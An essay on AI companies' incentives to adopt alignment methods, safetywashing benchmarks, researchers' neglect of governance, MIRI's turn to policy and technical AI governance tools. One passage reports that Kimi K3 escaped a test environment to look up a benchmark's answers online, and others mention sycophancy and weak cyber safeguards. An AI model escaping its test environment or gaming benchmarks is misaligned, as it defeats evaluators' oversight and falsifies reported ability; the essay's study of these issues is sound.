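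The open letter that MATS answered claimed nearly the opposite, that social reasons help to keep outsiders' ideas out of leading companies. Companies do at least look outside for ideas. Amazon says in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that it funds academic research on alignment techniques and borrows from what academic institutions present at conferences. More than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new ways to make a model forget part of its training. Neither example shows an outsider's method reaching a product. Funding research costs little compared with changing how a company trains its main model, so the letter could still be right about most ideas. Its claim that adoption won't happen "no matter what" is much harder to defend, because a single counterexample would refute it.

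A third view is that adoption depends on the company. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity) argues that without strong policy work, cautious companies will adopt more outside safety methods than reckless ones. The methods would slow the cautious companies, and because companies with more capable AI also develop it faster, the reckless ones would take the lead and keep it. This would be a serious side effect of alignment research, but the argument only applies to methods that slow development, since reckless companies have every reason to adopt a method that improves their products.

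### Three decisions about safeguards

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of an alignment method that companies adopted without needing to be persuaded. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, partly for safety reasons. Delaney and colleagues think its greatest benefit to companies is that it makes models more useful. It turns a language model that plausibly continues a piece of text into one that responds to what the user is asking for. It also makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or explain how to commit crimes, which protects the company's reputation and helps it comply with the law. Its alignment tax was also low, as InstructGPT had shown.

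The case is little help in judging the letter to MATS, because the inventors already worked at leading companies. It also shows that the market rewards the part of alignment that gives people answers they like. Strauss and colleagues call sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them, a dangerous side effect that alignment research has overlooked.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, faced a harder choice over its Kimi models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in 2026. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the public versions of the American models in the comparison do run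 with safeguards switched on.

K3 probably lacked effective blocks for practical and commercial reasons. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do little to monitor them or update the safeguards. Blocks also interfere with legitimate work. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI* describes complaints that closed American models had refused to analyse certain cyberattacks, while Chinese open-weight models handled sensitive security tasks without such restrictions. Technology leaders used K3 to argue that American restrictions were harming the country's competitiveness, which put pressure on other companies to loosen their safeguards.

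For the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot chose a safeguard that people cannot easily switch off after downloading the files. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to hacking from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. This is not strictly alignment, because it changes what the model can do rather than what it tries to do. Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the hacking material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

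The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Delaney and colleagues had warned in 2024 that leaving dangerous material out of training might not work well, because a model could infer the missing knowledge from other text, and that removing too much data could damage its general abilities. Their first warning looks right. There is less sign of general damage, as K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A coding score for the version without the cuts would be better evidence.

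The reduction had drawbacks for Moonshot. The skill it reduced also helps organisations find flaws in their own software, which Moonshot itself gives as a benefit of open-weight models. Moonshot also gave up a lead over the rival open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scores 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard depends on what other companies do, so if one of them releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can reduce the skill less and still meet the standard.

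Moonshot was under pressure from several directions, so its decision is poor evidence that companies adopt safeguards with serious drawbacks voluntarily. Besides the two institutes' findings, K3 had attracted scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The week before the release, China had also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The timing doesn't prove that any of this caused the cuts, but a company that expects such rules has more reason to accept the drawbacks.

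OpenAI once restricted its image generator from imitating real people but later removed the restrictions, which Strauss and colleagues say effectively enabled deepfakes. They also cite Meta, which allowed its chatbots to engage in explicit romantic role-play after lawsuits had accused Character.ai of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial competition, which they think leads companies to put engaging products ahead of wider effects on society. They infer this from what the companies did, and a blanket ban on pictures of real people also blocks satire and other legitimate uses. But both companies already had the restrictions in place and chose to loosen them, so they did not lack a method. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, likewise found that existing methods could have prevented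 many incidents.

### What companies chose to study

Companies' own research gives a broader picture of their incentives than three cases can. Delaney and colleagues searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large server for research papers, for the companies' work on safe AI development published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked for the company. They sorted the 80 papers into 11 areas by reading titles and abstracts, and used a language model to check the result. They considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful, and predicted how the companies' effort would change.

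| Research area | Papers | Predicted company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays high |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Rises somewhat |
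| Safety by design: new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees | 2 | Stays low |
| Model organisms: models with deliberate faults, for study | 1 | Stays low |
| Control: containing a model that may be misaligned | 0 | Rises somewhat |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays low |

Nearly two thirds of the papers were on human feedback or interpretability. Human feedback has an obvious commercial use, but interpretability has a less direct one. Because Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than profit does.

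Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to pursue model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Building a model organism, such as a deceptive model made for study, can alarm the public and give governments a reason to regulate. It may also make the company easier to sue for negligence, because it knew of the danger. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear whom to blame when systems from several companies cause harm together, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Safety by design would mean moving away from deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, which has no well-developed replacement. They concluded that these areas might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities funded them.

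The review is a snapshot of what three companies were willing to publish. Coding errors left relevant papers out of an earlier version, which was later corrected. The search also missed some of DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems. The review doesn't consider the values of staff and managers, which may help explain why Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite weak incentives.

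They predicted that companies would adopt control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. This forecast is a useful test of the letter to MATS because, if the letter is right, good results from outside should not affect whether companies adopt control.

Later studies divide the field differently, so they can't show whether the three low-incentive areas stayed neglected. They do suggest that companies kept concentrating on work they can do before release. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly worked on alignment and testing, and became less interested in problems that arise after release, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial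 uses.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the whole field and not only from companies. Of these, 34.9% were on interpretability, 19.3% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 18.2% on alignment training. Only 0.8% used evidence from systems in public use. Academics can't easily fill this gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong. As a result, outsiders have the least evidence about whether a method still works once millions of people use it.

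### Safetywashing

A company can also take credit for safety without adopting any alignment method. Suppose it trains a larger model, which scores higher on a truthfulness test, and announces progress on safety. If scores on that test rise whenever general ability rises, the company has done nothing for safety in particular. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigated how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, allow such claims.

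They took 26 language models trained for chat and collected their results on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale, so that each test had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

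score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared how the models ranked on it with how they ranked by capability score. Higher safety scores always meant safer behaviour. The comparison used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated a correlation below 40% as low.

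| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
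| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks examined were closely tied to general ability. The properties they measure still matter, since a model that repeats fewer myths is a better model, but companies will probably improve them anyway in the course of making better products. Companies may well adopt good ideas about these properties without a separate push. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable, so somebody has to make a separate effort to reduce them, as Moonshot did with hacking.

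The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A company could therefore report a better Brier score for its new model even if the model's calibration had not improved.

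Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to public relations and partly to researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants. They also describe "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. This is some support for the letter to MATS, because it means an author's standing affects how others classify the work. But companies do use tests that outsiders build. BBQ, a bias test that academics built, includes ambiguous questions that reveal bias and, for comparison, questions whose answers are clear from the text. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported such scores as a measure of safety.

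Some of the researchers summarised the study on the forum LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). One of the two main objections came from a reader who pointed out that correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If scores barely rise as models become more capable, the reader argued, nobody can advertise the rise as a great advance, even if the correlation is perfect. adamk largely agreed, and said the team had focused on correlation to have one standard measure for all benchmarks.

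The other objection was that the correlations describe the history of AI rather than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have done more safety work on them, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for weapons knowledge would weaken or even reverse. Choosing different models could also change the results. adamk accepted that the correlations prove no intrinsic connection and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical first step towards learning which safety problems will persist as models grow. adamk also suggested comparing only models with similar training, which would remove some of the confounding.

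Benchmarks have other weaknesses that Ren and colleagues did not measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 68% test only a single exchange with a model, although people often use AI systems for long conversations and tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks of safety and capability. Those meant to measure the same ability tended to rank models in a similar order, but those meant to measure the same kind of safety often did not. A concept such as fairness may have several parts that vary independently, so the paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

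*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Across all the models tested, how rarely a model completed harmful tasks had almost no relation to how well it recognised harmless behaviour, though this result was unstable with small groups of models. When safety tests disagree this much, a company can publish the one on which its model does best, and customers have no easy way to know how it would have scored on the others.

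## Why many technical researchers set governance aside

Laws, audits and public pressure could make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard or publish only its most flattering test results. Casper complains that most alignment researchers don't work on governance, while Byrnes answers that practically all the alignment researchers he can think of talk about it. Both could be right, because people often care about issues they never work on. Several surveys have recorded what technical researchers think about governance, but there is much less evidence about what they do about it.

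### What technical researchers think

The earliest of these surveys is dated, because it took place three years before ChatGPT. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent saw five issues from a list of 13, such as mass surveillance or the failure of critical AI systems. They rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Every issue scored around 2.5 except competition between the United States and China, which scored 1.8. The survey also found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 59% supported reviewing research before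 publication if it might do harm.

The same researchers had doubts about who should govern AI. On another scale from 0 to 3, they rated the trustworthiness of scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies above 2, and that of the European Union at 1.98. National governments scored lower, and respondents working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73. A researcher with these views could think AI governance is very important and still not want to help a government with it.

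Those were machine-learning researchers in general, but in 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. More than 55% wanted alignment to become a more multidisciplinary field, although they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea. These answers suggest that many respondents doubt a technical solution will be enough. But several written comments asked for psychologists and behavioural scientists, so "multidisciplinary" may not have included law. AE Studio also recruited its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers may be unusually worried about AI.

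*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., March 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, analysed 4,260 responses, and compared the results with 2023 surveys of the British public. Of the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups agreed more about harms, and both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries.

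When asked in an open question what one thing worried them most, nearly a quarter of researchers mentioned some form of bad use, such as crime or blind trust in a system's answers. Only 3.4% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 4% regulation, including some who feared too much of it. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for what people do with it. But two thirds of the researchers thought developers should be responsible for what their systems do in the world, so most did not fully accept this division.

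All three surveys measure opinions, so they can't show whether technical researchers neglect governance work. Someone who wants a pause in AI development may still spend every working hour on interpretability.

### What they do

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) gives more direct evidence, from a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about their habits. Of these, 32 did mainly technical work, 25 worked on governance, 26 did sociotechnical research, which treats a technology and the people around it as one system, and 10 did philosophical work. Each rated how often they collaborated with each of the four areas, from "never" to "always". Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration than either the governance or the sociotechnical group.

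The statistical tests compared how much each group collaborated in general, so they don't establish how often technical researchers work with governance researchers in particular. Technical researchers could have scored low because they rarely work with philosophers, for instance. The sample probably understates any gap, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference that exists to bring the disciplines together, and only seven respondents worked in industry. Even so, technical researchers who never collaborate with lawyers may still read and use their work.

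Joint papers show who works together without relying on anyone's memory. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) examines who writes with whom in AI safety, which includes work on alignment and interpretability, and AI ethics, which includes work on fairness and privacy. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers in these two areas from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of the links connected people in the same community, significantly more than in networks where the labels or the links were shuffled at random.

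They also looked for bridges between the two communities. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have each written with Ana, the shortest route between them runs through Ana. The paper's summary attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors, and the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes. The figure was still 86.4% after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration comes from the network having a few prolific authors and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics. The 83.1% figure also overstates how clean the divide is, because 51% of authors in the network had used keywords from both lists.

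This evidence bears on governance only indirectly, because the study measures the distance between safety and ethics. Its list of ethics keywords includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", along with terms such as "racial bias" and "facial recognition", while "AI arms race" is on the safety list. The study covers only computing conferences, so its network would not include a law article or think-tank report that an alignment researcher and a lawyer wrote together.

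Forum posts give another rough measure. The LessWrong post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* complained that the forum barely dealt with the subject. One reader went through recent posts with the "AI" tag and judged that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% might be. Another participant judged the same list by title alone and put the share at 12–15%. The second estimate implies a list of about 33 posts, so they disagreed about six or seven. The first reader had counted anything that bore on policy, including long news round-ups, while the second wanted posts mainly about policy. Even the lower figure is not negligible on a forum best known for technical discussion. But a post takes little time to write, and neither count shows how many of the writers do any work on governance.

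The most direct evidence of neglect comes from a different group, data scientists who build products. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation that was introducing a process for "responsible AI" (RAI). In 2023 they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions and interviewed some staff. The organisation had made templates and training material, and its governance team coached people through them, but the data scientists mostly ignored all this. One filled in a design template but skipped the parts on fairness and validation. Another team completed its forms after the work was finished, only to satisfy clients. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

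Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught the staff to think of responsible AI as a matter of race and gender, so the staff saw no problem with projects that involved neither. To test a remedy, they wrote software that generates surprising stories about the harm a person's own system might cause. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with the only disabled employee inside. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

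The trial measured attention during one session, and nobody checked whether the participants later built anything differently. The observations come from a single organisation, and the rules were its own, not a government's. Unlike these data scientists, alignment researchers have chosen to work on the dangers of AI. Still, the study shows that people can ignore governance without objecting to it, because they don't see what it has to do with their work.

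### Problems with clear answers

Casper attributes the technical focus to researchers' training in well-posed problems. A researcher can test whether a new training method makes a model flatter its users less, and colleagues can repeat the test. There is no comparable test for a draft law on incident reporting, and many other people will change the draft before a legislature passes it.

AE Studio similarly suspects that its respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability because progress in these areas is easier to measure and brings more prestige. This is a guess by a company that favours less popular approaches, and the respondents were choosing only between kinds of technical research.

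In interviews with 17 researchers, Bo and colleagues heard first-hand accounts of a related choice, whether to study people or only models. One interviewee said a colleague who ran large studies with human subjects wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months of work on a benchmark is enough for a good result. The same interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI, but dropped it after losing a grant. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about better benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

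A computer scientist who wanted to write about policy might well meet the same obstacles, but the survey suggests that career worries are not usually the main one. When asked what had kept them from doing research with people, respondents rated career worries 0.93 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of time 2.6.

Governance has well-posed problems too, so a preference for such problems is a poor reason to avoid it altogether. *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post from 2024, urges technical readers to study where the choke points are in the supply chain for advanced chips, and how a chip factory could get its equipment in a country that the United States can't sanction. These questions have answers, and an engineer is better placed to find them than most lawyers.

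### Doubts about what governance can achieve

Some researchers also believe that governance cannot solve the hard part of the problem, which is working out how to build a safe system. A law can only forbid companies to build a dangerous one. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* accepted that policy was good to have but called it "fundamentally a short-term delaying advantage". The commenter argued that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI, and that the time before then is short compared with the time after, so any chance researchers have of improving the result matters more than delaying it.

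But alignment researchers could use the delay. If they need ten more years and companies will build superintelligence in five, a five-year delay could decide the outcome. This is presumably why so many of AE Studio's respondents wanted a pause while continuing to do technical work. The commenter's argument is stronger against a permanent ban. Another participant thought any ban would have too many gaps to last even a generation. Someone else in the thread replied that restricting chips does not require everyone's consent, and that stopping people from making semiconductors is easier than stopping them from learning ideas that "fit on a napkin".

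Another comment illustrated the choice with numbers. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 50% if people try to solve alignment, and 99% if they try to ban dangerous AI without solving it, should work on alignment. If those estimates were instead 99% and 95%, the person should support a ban, even though it would probably fail. The commenter added that an optimist whose first estimate had fallen to 10% could sensibly keep publishing technical papers. The commenter used the example to sketch how Yudkowsky had changed his mind, but another reader objected that by early 2023 Yudkowsky would already have put the first estimate at about 98%.

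Much of the disagreement about governance therefore comes from different forecasts, and a researcher who sets governance aside may just be more hopeful about alignment. But the sketch treats the two kinds of work as competing. In the worked example above, better research and wider adoption each made the other more valuable, as do a delay and the research done during it.

### Distaste for politics

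Some technical researchers think politics is hopeless. According to a comment on *Our current big stupid*, Yudkowsky still believed in early 2023 that anyone working on AI policy was naive. He suggested that they first find out how hard policy is by trying to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

Another commenter cited an American study of which policies become law. In its model, the preferences of average citizens had a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. Someone replied with a podcast discussion of the study, which pointed out that the model explained only 7% of the variation in which policies passed. That makes it weak evidence that politics is closed to ordinary people. If the weights were right, they would be a reason to persuade elites. ControlAI, a campaign group, has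 since persuaded some British legislators to sign a statement on extinction risk after approaching them by cold email.

Another worry is that politics corrupts honest discussion. An old saying on LessWrong is that politics is "the mind-killer", because people stop weighing evidence once they are defending a side. In the thread under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one commenter argued that people on the forum are expected to say what is true whatever the social consequences, while politics requires some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient facts. Other commenters feared that AI would split people along party lines, as Covid had.

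A reply in that thread quoted the public strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did alignment research for many years. MIRI thinks that other organisations water down their message in public, that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could justify the drastic measures it wants. MIRI talks more about halting AI, which can unite people, than about the divisive question of whose values a powerful AI should have. The sceptical commenter was unconvinced by the reply and suspected that even MIRI had begun to choose its subjects for political reasons.

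The criticism is fair, since everyone who speaks in public chooses what to leave out. But technical researchers do this too. The doctoral student who planned to slip social questions into a thesis was also choosing what to let an adviser see. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* proposes a more practical limit. People who ask governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties are unavoidably doing politics, but they can stay out of unrelated arguments, such as those over immigration or the Middle East. This would not remove the temptation to shade the truth about AI, but it would give people of different parties fewer reasons to stop listening.

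Participants in the thread under *Our current big stupid* also mention LessWrong's libertarian leanings. AE Studio measured how much its survey respondents valued individual freedom and disliked government control. Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty, and this score was the best predictor of whether a person supported a pause. Most of them supported one anyway, so a dislike of government can't be the main explanation for the group as a whole.

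### Employers and training

An AI company employee who campaigns for a law that would delay the company's next model acts against their employer's interests. Interpretability research creates no such conflict, and may even improve the product. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* describes how closely safety researchers and AI companies are connected. Safety researchers from OpenAI founded Anthropic, which then raised $580 million, mostly from people who liked its promise to take safety more seriously.

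Other researchers seem to worry about such influence. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Those who worked in companies were more likely than the rest to think the public worries too much about AI. A manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that people trust the companies' evidence because the companies have the best scientists, but that the companies also have business reasons to make their models look robust.

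None of this shows that a company has kept an alignment researcher away from governance. Company staff may be less worried because less worried people take jobs there. Employees have also acted against their employers. In 2018, more than 3,000 people at Google signed a petition against its work on Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense. In the 2019 survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, though people don't always do what they say in surveys. Employers' interests also can't explain why academics, who made up most of Bo and colleagues' respondents, avoid governance.

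A lack of training routes would affect everybody. In the LessWrong thread about governance, the commenter Charbel-Raphaël wrote that very few technical people are willing to reconsider their careers, that others don't know how to, and that only a handful of programmes go beyond an introductory course. *Techies Wanted*, a guide to policy work for people with technical backgrounds, also finds that many of them are unaware of the careers open to them outside research. Bo and colleagues recommend that students have two supervisors from different fields, so that what a student can learn does not depend on one supervisor's interests.

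These are the easiest obstacles to remove, because nobody has to change their mind about politics or how hard alignment is. But more courses would help only the people who want to switch to governance. Charbel-Raphaël put unwillingness first, and none of the four surveys asked technical researchers whether they would switch if they could.

### Leaving governance to specialists

Many technical researchers could defend setting governance aside as a division of labour. Someone who is good at mathematics but bad at persuasion may help most by working on alignment and donating to a governance organisation. Byrnes had this division in mind when he compared AI with virus laboratories. This explanation also fits the surveys better than the others do, because it predicts that technical researchers will support governance in principle but seldom take part in it.

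The arrangement depends partly on enough people doing governance research. McAleese's counts suggest that the technical and non-technical sides are now fairly close in size, though not everyone on the non-technical side does governance research. The two groups also have to talk to each other. Suppose alignment researchers come to believe that a safe superintelligence will take ten years longer to build than an unsafe one. Governance researchers would need to know this so they could plan for a ten-year pause, which is a very different project from a reporting rule.

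Technical and governance researchers may already see AI risks differently. Bo and colleagues described four risks, from programmers losing their skills to human extinction, and asked how likely it was that each had already begun to appear. Governance researchers gave higher ratings than technical researchers did. The survey can't show which group is right, but researchers who work together would at least find out that they disagree. But 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area of research, so the specialists may be less separate than their job titles suggest.

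### MIRI's change of course

MIRI is the clearest example of alignment researchers taking up governance. According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it mainly built communities of people concerned about existential risk from about 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions, and from 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on alignment research that involved more engineering. In the update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would be its top priority.

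MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. These are the two forecasts in the numerical sketch above, and both had changed in favour of governance.

The second reason may have mattered more. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* recalled that MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about alignment since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and especially since their own research agenda collapsed in 2019. If that is right, MIRI had despaired of alignment years before it turned to policy. By the time it did, ChatGPT had come out and the public had proved more open to regulating AI than people in the field expected. That would mean MIRI had stayed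 out of governance more because it believed politics was hopeless than because it was confident in technical work.

MIRI's new objective is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). MIRI now puts policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of alignment research, though it still supports some alignment work. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams for this work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public argument, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

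The change was not easy. When MIRI (2024) posted its strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether its staff, probably hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, could do a job that needed quite different skills. Few other alignment organisations have the same reason to make such a change. MIRI believes catastrophe is extremely likely without an international halt, which is a gloomier view than most, and AE Studio found that alignment researchers were more hopeful about making progress than they expected one another to be.

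MIRI's example supports Casper's argument less than it might seem to. MIRI and Casper both want governments to slow or stop AI development, but Casper thinks current alignment methods are probably good enough, while MIRI turned to governments because it expects nobody to have adequate methods in time.

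## Technical tools that make rules enforceable

If governments ever agreed to the halt that MIRI wants, each would need to know whether the others had stopped. Regulators face a smaller version of this problem whenever a company reports that it has followed a rule. The field of technical AI governance tries to provide ways to check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Casper co-wrote the paper, which was published in a journal in 2025. He and Anka Reuel now lead a laboratory at Harvard that develops such tools, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page.

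### What the field covers

Reuel and colleagues describe three uses of technical research in AI governance. It can show where governments need to act. For example, someone who tracks how fast AI-generated video is improving can warn officials about fake footage before it becomes common. It can also help officials choose between options, such as requiring developers to register their models or to publish information, when the better choice depends on technical details. Finally, it can create means of enforcement. An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers may miss a lot, so better ways of testing under those conditions would make an audit rule more effective.

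"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" sorts the field's problems by four targets and six capacities. A target is the part of AI that a problem concerns, and a capacity is what someone needs to be able to do. The targets are data, computing power (compute), models and their algorithms, and deployment, which is the use of finished systems.

| Capacity | What it means | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
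| Assessment | Finding out what a system can do and what harm it may cause | Telling from a data centre's routine records whether a customer is training a large model, even if the customer disguises the work |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine a system | Letting an auditor study a model's internals without being able to copy the model |
| Verification | Checking a specific claim | Confirming where an exported chip is |
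| Security | Preventing theft, misuse and tampering | Enclosing a chip so that nobody can open it unnoticed, without blocking its cooling or connections |
| Operationalization | Turning a goal into a requirement that people can test | Finding a better sign of risk than the compute used in training |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and affects society | Collecting reports of incidents that never reach the news |

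The first four capacities apply to each target separately. For instance, verifying data includes proving that a developer trained a model on the dataset it declared, while verifying deployment includes recognising AI-generated pictures. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but Reuel and colleagues describe smuggling them as straightforward, because nobody can tell where a chip is after it has left the country. One proposal for enforcing the restrictions is to have trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip also needs an identity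 that nobody can copy, or the smuggler could leave a decoy in the permitted country to answer the messages.

Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they discuss hypothetical and make no claims about their feasibility. Some of the aims conflict, since giving more outsiders access to a model makes the model harder to secure. Some tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that reports what a chip is computing might help a government spy on legitimate users.

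### A threshold on training compute

Even a simple rule can depend heavily on tools like these. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

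A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

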